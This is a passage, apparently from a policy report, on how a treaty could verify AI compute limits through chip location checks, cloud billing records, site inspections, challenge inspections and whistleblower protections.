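| Location checks | Near term | Whether a chip is where the registry lists it |
| Proof of training | Needs research | How much compute went into a model |
| Meters built into chips | Needs research | How much arithmetic each chip has performed |

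The measures that could directly establish a run's total FLOP are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop built-in meters, and another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use. For at least several years, inspectors would have to work out the total from records and visits.

The easiest records to combine are those that cloud companies already keep for billing. Each company sees only its own part of a shared run, and Kryś and colleagues say detecting the whole run will be difficult unless providers share information. Heim and Pilz suggest that governments set up a programme for sharing it. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, so few companies would have to take part.

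Providers' records work well when a government is trying to catch a private developer, but much less well when the government itself is pooling the clusters, because it could control what the companies report. Ansari therefore considers these records a good basis for domestic rules but of limited use in a treaty. Foreign inspectors would need to see the original records and compare them with their own measurements at the sites.

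To check a chip's location, a trusted computer sends it a coded question and times the reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 1 millisecond means the chip can't be more than 150 kilometres away. A network of several dozen such computers might cost less than a million dollars over several years, according to a study that Ansari cites, and H100s already have some of the necessary security features. These checks would help keep a registry accurate, but they couldn't expose a pooled run by themselves, because all the chips might be where their owners had declared them.

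Site visits can be used now and have a long history in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency combines them with more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. But visits require more staff as the number of sites grows. Ten large commercial sites would be manageable, while hundreds would be a major undertaking. The draft treaty lets authorities require a country to move its chips into fewer sites if there are too many sites to monitor.

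Scher and colleagues propose challenge inspections for suspected sites that a country has not declared. The country would have to grant access within 24 hours and could face at most 20 such inspections a year. But each inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, the two countries most able to assemble a large pool. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Each would also run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the treaty body learned, which might reveal a violation but wouldn't give inspectors access to the site.

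Ansari also cites Mueller's more sceptical argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. This objection is strongest for small models and consumer hardware. A frontier-scale run on commercial clusters still needs hundreds of thousands of specialised chips at staffed sites visible by satellite.

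Staff at the sites may be the best source of evidence on whether the sites are working together. Operators at each site have to install the training software, deal with faults and explain to customers why their chips are unavailable, so a run across ten sites probably involves more witnesses than a run at one. Scher and colleagues would make retaliation against whistleblowers a treaty violation, cancel secrecy agreements that stop them from reporting, and offer them and their families asylum. Five of the eight proposals include protections of this kind. These protections need no new hardware, but they depend on employees knowing what the run is for and having a safe way to reach someone outside the country.
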